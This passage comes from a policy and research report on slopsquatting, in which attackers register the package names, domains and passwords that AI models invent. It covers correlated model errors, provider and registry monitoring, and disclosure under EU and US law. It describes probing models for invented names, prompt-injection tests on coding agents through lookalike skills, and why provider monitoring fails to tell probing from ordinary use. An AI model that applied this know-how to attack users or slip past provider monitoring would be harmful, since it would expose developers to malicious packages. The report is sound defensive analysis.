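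Most settings and tools fall in between. Several database configurations may be acceptable, but some are safer than others, so a model that chose among them at random would give some users a less safe one. Schneier's point about the drawbacks of diversity applies here. It is better for a model to recommend one configuration that experts have checked, with the password and keys chosen at random, than five that nobody has checked.

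### Changing provider

Users could also get more variety by using different companies' models. How much this would help depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

When different models get a multiple-choice question wrong, they very often choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models did this when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Models may therefore be making more similar mistakes as they improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

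Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation remained when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, so leaked answers do not explain it.

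It is less clear how alike models are when a question has many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers per open-ended request from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own distinctive style. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river or a weaver.

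*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes much of this. The original study treated two answers as nearly the same if they scored above 0.8 on a similarity scale, but 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored that high. The newer paper found many rarer metaphors besides the dominant one, and found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. It does not settle whether models are unusually alike.

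Neither study is very informative about slopsquatting. Two metaphors about rivers may count as similar, but an attacker needs an exact match, because package names that differ by one letter are separate registrations. The multiple-choice results are also of limited use, because a model can choose from only a few wrong options in those tests, whereas it can invent any number of package names. Churilov's measurements of package names are more relevant, and they show much less agreement between models.

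A user who changed provider would therefore avoid many of the old model's invented names but be exposed to the new model's. Changing provider would not help with the 104 names that all five models invented, which made up 42 per cent of all mentions of invented names. If these names come from shared training data or shared naming habits, as Churilov suggests, no single company can remove them from its competitors' answers.

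A user of an unpopular model may still be safer if attackers concentrate on the popular ones. But registering a package is free, so attackers can target both. If many people switched to unpopular models, the errors would be spread more widely and the attacker would register more packages, as in the example with twenty names.

Using several models in one company could even increase the risk. Schneier argues that two systems are little better than one, and that a diverse network is open to attacks on any of its parts. If half the developers on a project use one assistant and half use another, an attacker can attack the project through names either model invents.

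Asking several models the same question and taking the most common answer is also unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often rejected it because the others had made the same mistake.

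## What providers and registries could monitor

More varied answers would do little to stop slopsquatting, but someone might notice an attack in time to prevent harm. Nobody, though, is in a position to watch the whole sequence, from the attacker's first question to the installation of the malicious package:

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Questions to its models and the names in the answers | Who registers a name, and whether anyone installs the package |
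| Registry | Requests for packages that don't exist, new packages and the accounts that publish them | Where a user got the name |
| Security company | New registrations and the contents of packages and websites | Other people's conversations with models |

Coding agents give the provider some of the information the registry has. When an agent runs an install command, the result normally goes back to the model, so the provider may be able to see that an installation failed. Companies that run domain name servers see lookups of domains that don't exist. Predictable passwords leave no such record, and only the provider can see which ones its model has given out.

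Each provider also sees only part of what an attacker does with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve different models at different points. Anthropic can sometimes catch a propaganda campaign while attackers are still preparing it, but can no longer see the campaign once it goes live.

### No published ban for probing

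There seems to be no published case of a provider detecting this kind of probing or banning an account for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of its cyber cases involves probing a model for answers that other users receive. The closest case involves a Russian espionage group that used Claude to research and register domains, but the group used them to send phishing e-mails, not to catch people who had asked Claude for a web address.

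The February and May issues of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also contain no such case. In May, the group matched the activity it had observed to twelve entries in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which did not include either of the two entries on invented names. The case studies listed in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams, covert influence operations and the targeting of individuals.

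A larger sample from Anthropic is less informative about probing than its size suggests. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified their activity using ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of cyberattacks. MITRE links many ATLAS entries to an equivalent in ATT&CK but gives none for probing, so an account banned for probing would have had no obvious place in the results.

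The lack of cases in the reports is only weak evidence that attackers don't probe models. Anthropic publishes what it considers its most notable and novel cases, and a provider can't ban an account for something it doesn't recognise as abuse. The reports also don't support Amazon's remark that attackers have begun to probe AI coding systems.

### What providers look for

Providers describe their monitoring only in general terms. Anthropic says in *Threat Intelligence* that it finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Google limits abuse of its Gemini models by using classifiers (programs that sort requests or accounts into acceptable and suspicious), building protections into the models, and disabling malicious accounts.

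The abuse most similar to probing is unauthorised distillation, in which a company collects a model's answers to train its own model. Both involve sending a model many questions and keeping the answers. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in account data and uses purpose-built classifiers. It may also require users to verify their identity. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that Google's systems recognised in real time.

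Providers that can detect distillation may not be able to detect probing. In the campaign that Google caught, attackers tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary, and one of their prompts contained an odd instruction about the language of that reasoning. Someone who probes a model for invented names wants the answers that ordinary users get, and can get them by asking ordinary questions. Unit 42 also expects attackers to use prompts that resemble everyday use.

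Traffic volume also differs. Anthropic says a distillation campaign it attributes to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Churilov's study sent fewer than 80,000 questions to two Anthropic models over about a week.

Defenders have little guidance on what evidence to look for. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, connects attacks to countermeasures through the files, logs and other digital traces an attack involves, but MITRE has not yet listed any such traces for probing.

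### A sweep for $1,160

Churilov's estimate of $1,160 covers 215,357 requests, or about half a cent each, including a first attempt with GPT-5.4-mini whose answers Churilov discarded. The cost varied widely between providers:

| Provider | Requests | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (two models) | 79,933 | $629 |
| Google | 39,969 | $427 |
| OpenAI | 55,486 | $94 |
| DeepSeek | 39,969 | $11 |

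Churilov, an independent researcher, paid for the study personally, apart from a free credit from Google. An attacker would not need special access or an unusual budget either, so a provider can't identify attackers by looking for large purchases.

A provider also can't assume that someone who asks thousands of such questions is an attacker. Anyone repeating Churilov's study would send the same public questions. Unit 42's study would have needed about 4.1 million requests if it asked both models every question at all three temperatures. The largest known probing efforts therefore come from researchers, and blocking them would remove much of the public evidence about the problem.

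Even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 20 of whom are preparing an attack. A detector that catches all 20 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate 500 innocent users for every attacker.

Monitoring also can't cover open-weight models that run on other people's computers. One of these, DeepSeek V3.2, invented all 104 names that the five models in Churilov's study have in common, so even perfect monitoring by the other three companies would not have kept those names secret.

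### The privacy cost of inspecting questions

A provider can learn almost nothing about a user's motive from one programming question. To detect probing, it would have to store each user's questions and compare them over time, including those of the vast majority who are only writing software.

Such questions can contain much more than package names. While investigating distillation, Anthropic found that Chinese AI companies had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude, probably without telling them. The conversations contained names, e-mail addresses and company data from hundreds of people, and in one case working credentials for a Russian government database. The companies that forwarded the conversations bear most of the blame, but the case shows that a provider's staff may see the private data of people who have done nothing wrong when they examine suspicious traffic.

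Providers already intrude on users' privacy to some extent to catch spies and extortionists, whose requests may reveal their intent. Monitoring for probing would have a much smaller benefit, because most of the people flagged would be innocent and an attacker can learn many of the same names from an open-weight model.

### Checking the model instead of its users

Before releasing a model, a provider could check its answers for invented package names. It could ask the model a large set of programming questions, extract the package names from the answers and look them up in the registries. This requires no customer data and doesn't depend on suspecting any user.

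Churilov's study suggests that the lookups would be easy. For the corrected version, Churilov checked 2,464 candidate names in two rounds that took less than two and a half hours in total. The 14,821 requests produced no server errors and never exceeded a registry's rate limit, although Churilov sent each site at most one request a second. A provider could work faster with its own copy of the registries' lists. At 20 characters per name, the lists for PyPI and npm would take about 100 megabytes.

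The provider could also check answers as the model gives them to users. This would catch names that come up only when people ask questions that no test includes. Software would have to read the answers, but it would not need to record who had asked. If the provider kept a local copy of the lists, it also wouldn't have to send names from private conversations to a registry.

A provider can catch names that attackers register later by recording when its model first gives a package name that doesn't exist, then checking periodically whether anyone has registered it. Churilov found 25 registrations this way, or roughly one a week. If a provider tracked a hundred times as many names and found the same rate, it would have about a hundred new packages to inspect each week, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

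The provider would need to filter more than import names out of its list. Some names may belong to companies' private packages, which don't appear in public registries, so a list of names from real conversations could reveal companies' internal software. The provider could reduce this risk by keeping only names that its model gives to many unconnected users.

Such a check would also miss invented names from older open-weight models that people run themselves. And it would show only which packages the model recommends, not how many people try to install them.

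### Registries' logs of failed requests

The registries' own logs are the most direct record of the missing packages that people try to install. When an installer requests a package that doesn't exist, the registry returns an error, and its server can log the package's name, the time and the requesting computer's address. Each failed request comes from a person or program that tried to get the package, not from a question that a researcher chose.

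The logs don't show where the name came from. Some failed requests come from typing mistakes or faulty instructions, and others from companies' computers looking for an internal package in the public registry. Developers may also check whether a name is free before publishing a package. Research also causes failed requests. Churilov looked up 1,724 missing Python names four times each, which would have produced almost 7,000 failed requests at PyPI.

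To identify names that models invent, a registry could look for names that many unconnected computers request, especially if the requests begin soon after a new model is released. It could also compare its logs with a provider's list of invented names, if the provider were willing to share one.

The source of a name hardly matters for protecting users, though. If thousands of people try to install a package that doesn't exist, letting a stranger register the name is dangerous, whether those people got it from a model or from an old tutorial. The registry could block the name or inspect the first package that anyone uploads under it. If one in a hundred of PyPI's new projects had a name that had already received many failed requests, reviewing only those projects would take about 220 hours a year, instead of almost 22,000 for all of them.

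The same information would be useful to an attacker, which is why some people call these logs "toxic waste". Every failed request contains the name of a package that someone tried to install and that an outsider may be able to register. An attacker with the logs wouldn't need to query a model, and could also see how many people try to install each package, which probing can't show. The logs might also contain the names of companies' internal packages, which an attacker could use for dependency confusion.

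A registry that uses its logs in this way therefore has to protect them. It could restrict access to a few security staff, remove users' IP addresses and delete old entries. It could still publish totals without package names, such as the number of missing packages that were each requested from more than a hundred networks in a month. Outsiders could then estimate the size of the problem, but attackers wouldn't learn which names to register.

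## Disclosure by researchers and providers

A researcher who finds that a model keeps giving people an invented name can tell the model's provider, which may be able to change the model, or the registry, which can block the name. A provider that finds such a name can also tell the registry, or warn the company whose brand the name imitates. Regulators and the public cannot block a name, but they can use reports to judge how serious the problem is and whether providers are doing enough about it.

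In nearly all published examples, researchers reported their findings to companies. The laws mostly cover what providers tell regulators. There seems to be no published case of a provider sending a registry the nonexistent names its own model generates, although a registry could act on such a list immediately.

### How Churilov's list became public

On 29 April 2026, the day after the last model had answered, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of names that all five models had invented, to give them time to act before the study came out. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outsiders, and its support site directed them to a bug bounty programme that did not suit academic research. Socket reviewed the npm names instead, but it can't block them because it doesn't run npm.

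The next day, Churilov put the whole list in the study's public code repository by mistake. A copy also went into an open research archive, which recorded 20 downloads. Churilov noticed the mistake on 23 July and told Socket. In August, Churilov deleted the list from the current version of the repository, but it remained in the repository's history and in the archive. Churilov did not clear the history, restrict the archived copy or tell PyPI about the leak until 7 November. Someone had copied the repository on 26 July, and that copy still contains the list, so Churilov treats the list as public. Removing it completely on 23 July would have kept it out of that copy.

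Earlier versions of the paper also listed 18 of the names. The November version includes only names that no outsider can register. According to that version, Churilov plans to share each model's results with its provider, so the companies that could change the models will apparently get the results after everyone else.

### Whether publication led to registrations

The leak let Churilov test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Before checking the registries, Churilov wrote down a plan to compare the 104 published names with 128 unpublished ones that exactly four of the five models had invented. Churilov then kept only names that had counterparts of similar length and frequency in the other group, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

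By 7 November, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −6.9 to +2.5. Churilov concludes that publication had no detectable effect.

This rules out only a large effect. About 1 per cent of all the invented names were registered in this period, so about one registration would be expected among 87 names even if publication had no effect. The chance of seeing none is 42 per cent if the true share is 1 per cent, and 17 per cent if publication doubles it to 2. Churilov calculates that the study would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if publication had raised the share from 1 to about 10.5 per cent. The interval excludes an increase that large, but it still allows for publication more than doubling the 2 per cent found among the unpublished names.

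The leak was also a weak test of what happens when such a list is published. The list had 20 recorded downloads and one known copy, so quite possibly no attacker ever saw it. PyPI's security team had received the list a day before it leaked, and if the team blocked any of the names in response, that would have hidden an effect of the leak. Registry rules also kept outsiders from registering many of the published names.

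Only one of the published names was registered, 47 days after it appeared, and the package is empty. It was among the 13 current names printed in the paper itself and was not part of the matched comparison. Nobody registered any of the 91 names that were only in the leaked list. One registration out of 13 could easily be chance, but more people presumably read the paper than searched its repository, so the result is not much of an argument for printing names.

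Keeping the names secret may not work for long either. Security researchers often agree to an embargo, keeping a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. In a May 2026 discussion on an Openwall mailing list (Openwall, 2026), one participant was tempted to give up on embargoes for flaws found with a language model, because others could easily find the same flaws. The discussion concerned ordinary software flaws, but the argument is stronger for invented names, because a model that gives a researcher a name will probably give it to an attacker too. But a registry can prohibit a name without writing a patch, so even a short embargo could be enough.

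### Eleven reports about repositories and skills

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to eleven companies and projects, ten of which had replied by the time the paper came out. The table summarises the replies, all from 2026.

| Recipient | Date of reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Not a security risk, since users may create repositories under any available name |
| Cline | 4 March | Will consider warnings or other safeguards |
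| Cursor | 23 March | Not eligible for a reward, because the programme excludes prompt injection |
| Google | 22 April | Passed to the product team, which will decide whether a fix is needed |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Out of scope without a further, verifiable effect on the security of a covered service |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | Out of scope, because a trusted user installs the skill |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Excluded, as a matter of model behaviour in other companies' products |
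| xAI | 7 and 19 May | Out of scope for the bounty programme; the safety team later acknowledged the report |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Agrees that there is a risk and is considering several changes |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | Not a vulnerability, given how the product isolates its agents |
| ZeroClaw | None | Received the report on 15 May |

Several recipients said that others were responsible for the problem. GitHub blamed hallucinations and the behaviour of coding tools, while Anthropic pointed to the tools' makers and to its exclusion of attacks that hijack dependencies. Each has a point, because the attack needs a wrong answer, a tool that acts on it and a platform that lets a stranger claim the name. But no company has to fix the whole problem if each considers only its own part.

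Cursor and OpenClaw gave less convincing replies. They treated the attack as a user choosing untrusted content, but in the tests the user asked for a well-known project or skill and the assistant picked the wrong one.

ClawHub gave the most useful response. It is considering whether to reserve risky names, check new skills whose identifiers are close to existing ones, and require assistants to search for a skill before installing it.

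A company that rejects a report to its bug bounty programme won't pay for it but may still fix the problem. Cursor's command-line tool searched far more often in its 8 April version than in its January version. This fits the change the researchers wanted, but nothing shows that their report caused it. Anthropic also directed the researchers to a separate address for problems with its models, but they had received no answer.

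According to the paper, the researchers informed the affected vendors before publication, but its list of companies still to inform includes the makers of Windsurf and Copilot, both of which the researchers had successfully attacked in tests. They withheld the skill that carried their hostile instructions but printed many of the wrong identifiers that the models had given. They also deleted their harmless copies at the end of the study, which can make the names available again unless the platform reserves them. It would be safer for researchers to hand a placeholder over to the platform.

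### What Unit 42 and Irregular published

Unit 42 was more careful about what it published. Its post partly hides the domains in its six cases and offers full details of the malicious sites on request. Unit 42 shared its findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange such information. The post doesn't mention notifying the two model providers or the 913 brands.

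Warning a brand could be cheap and useful. At the usual fees, the brand could buy all of its domains on the watchlist for less than $3,000 a year, a trivial cost for a large bank, or buy only the few that the models repeat most. Palo Alto Networks instead protects its customers by blocking known malicious sites. Members of the alliance can protect their customers too, but this does not help people who use other security products.

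Irregular, by contrast, published all 50 passwords it sampled from each model. It gave AI companies advice publicly but doesn't mention contacting them privately first. Sky News, which had the exclusive, reports that Google and Anthropic declined to comment. Gizmodo asked both companies and OpenAI for comment and had received no answer when it published.

Nobody can block a password the way a registry blocks a package name, so the people who use it have to change it. They need some way to find out that they should. Publishing the passwords lets users recognise their own, but it also lets attackers use them without querying the model. Irregular could have sent the passwords to services that collect leaked ones. Some websites check these services before they accept a new password.

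A published list of passwords also goes out of date. The most common Claude password in the Sky News report made up 10 of 50 answers, while Irregular's post has a different one that made up 18 of 50. The two samples may come from different versions of Claude. The password Claude gives most often can change with a newer model, but people who took the old one will still be using it.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

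The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced models, to report serious incidents. A recital, which explains the purpose of the law, says that they should do so without undue delay if the development or use of a model causes one, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

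- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider doesn't have to report an invented name that nobody has registered, however often its model repeats the name, because it has not caused any of these. The same is true of a predictable password that nobody has exploited.

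A code of practice explains how providers can meet this duty. The code is voluntary, and providers may comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

The code's safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. That involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough.

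The five-day deadline would fit a case in which a coding agent installs a malicious package and the attacker then breaks into a company. It is less clear that the Act would require a report, because its definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches and, under the code, the Act's definitions take precedence. The breach might therefore count only if it also seriously harmed property or something else the definition covers.

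The code also defines a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A harmless placeholder that thousands of people install might well be one. But providers need to report data on near misses only as part of a pattern connected to an actual serious incident.

### What a provider would know, and whom it would tell

A provider often can't tell that its model led someone to a malicious package, because it doesn't see who registers package names. The code partly makes up for this by requiring companies that sign it to also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and others to report incidents. These companies should therefore read studies like Churilov's.

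However, incident databases can be misleading. Spira and colleagues registered harmless copies and built no botnet, but the OECD's incident monitor labels their work an "AI incident" in which harm has occurred. Its entry, *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware*, describes attackers registering names with malware. An AI system wrote the assessment, and the site warns readers not to present it as the OECD's official view. The mistake still matters because the European Commission (2025), in draft guidance on a related duty for high-risk AI systems, says the Act's incident monitoring should match the OECD's framework where possible.

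A provider that does report an incident sends the report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The code doesn't require it to inform the registry or the brand. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and any response. The provider can submit its analysis of the model's outputs later, and its final report is due within 60 days after it resolves the incident. A registry that relied on this process might learn the name of a malicious package months late, or not at all.

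Providers may hesitate to report for fear of blame. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* notes that the Commission has also published a form for these reports.

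### The Cyber Resilience Act and three state laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fits the problem better, because it covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A coding agent that installs any package its model suggests, without checking it, arguably has one. It is less obvious that a model has one if it only gives a wrong package name, particularly when a person reads the name in a chat window and decides what to do. The Act applies to software that companies put on the EU market, including online services that the software needs to work. A chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside it.

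Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability once they learn that someone is actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both to a national cybersecurity team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in someone's system, which a harmless trial or a registration does not provide. If an agent installed a malicious package, the duty would fall on the agent's maker, which may not be the model's developer.

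American state laws require reports only of much more serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain deaths and injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Developers would not have to report an invented name, and they almost certainly wouldn't have to report an ordinary malicious package either.

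New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. Both also focus on severe harm from frontier models, so they are unlikely to cover slopsquatting.

### The case for a specific duty

None of these laws clearly requires a provider to tell a registry about a dangerous name before anyone is harmed. A specific duty could fill this gap by requiring a provider to tell the registry, or the owner of the imitated brand, within a fixed time of learning that its model was repeatedly giving users a registrable name.

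A one-week deadline would often be short enough, because in the cases that Churilov and Unit 42 recorded, an invented name usually stayed unclaimed for at least 13 days. If the deadline starts only after an attack, that time has already passed.

Voluntary reporting has also worked poorly. Churilov could not find a suitable contact at npm, and most of the companies that heard from Spira and colleagues said the problem was out of scope. A legal duty would force each provider to make someone responsible for these names, and registries would need an address to receive them.

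The five models Churilov tested have only a few invented names in common, but those names come up often, so even a short report could help a registry a lot. A provider can't see which names its competitors' models invent, but it can count how often its own model gives each name.

### The case against

One objection to disclosure is that there is no bug to report. CircleID argues that phantom squatting comes from the way language models generate text and that security experts cannot fix it. This is a good reason not to treat a model's general tendency to invent names as a vulnerability, since every provider would have to report every model. It is a weaker reason not to report particular names, because a registry can block those one by one without any change to the model.

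Requiring providers to report invented package names could overwhelm PyPI's small security staff, because models invent far more names than they could check. If providers reported every name to avoid a fine, the few dangerous ones would be hard to find. The requirement would need a threshold, such as a minimum number of unconnected users who received the name, but nobody has published the data needed to set one.

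The known harm is also small, since Churilov could confirm malware under only one invented name. The true number could be higher, but a new law is hard to justify on this evidence when registries could ask providers to share the same lists voluntarily.

A duty to report these names could even make things worse. It would create regularly updated lists of names worth registering, and these could leak, as Churilov's list did a day after its first disclosure. It might also discourage testing, because a provider that never checks its model's answers would have no names to report. Lawmakers could also require the checks, but that would be a much bigger burden, especially for small developers of open-weight models.

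A voluntary arrangement between the largest providers and registries would avoid some of these problems and show how many reports are useful. Registries could start by accepting private lists from researchers and providers, and providers could start by reporting the names their models repeat most. If providers declined to take part, the case for a legal duty would be stronger.

Predictable passwords would need a different rule, because no registry can withdraw them. The provider would have to warn the users who received them, which it can do only if it has kept their conversations. Requiring products to use a random generator for passwords is simpler.
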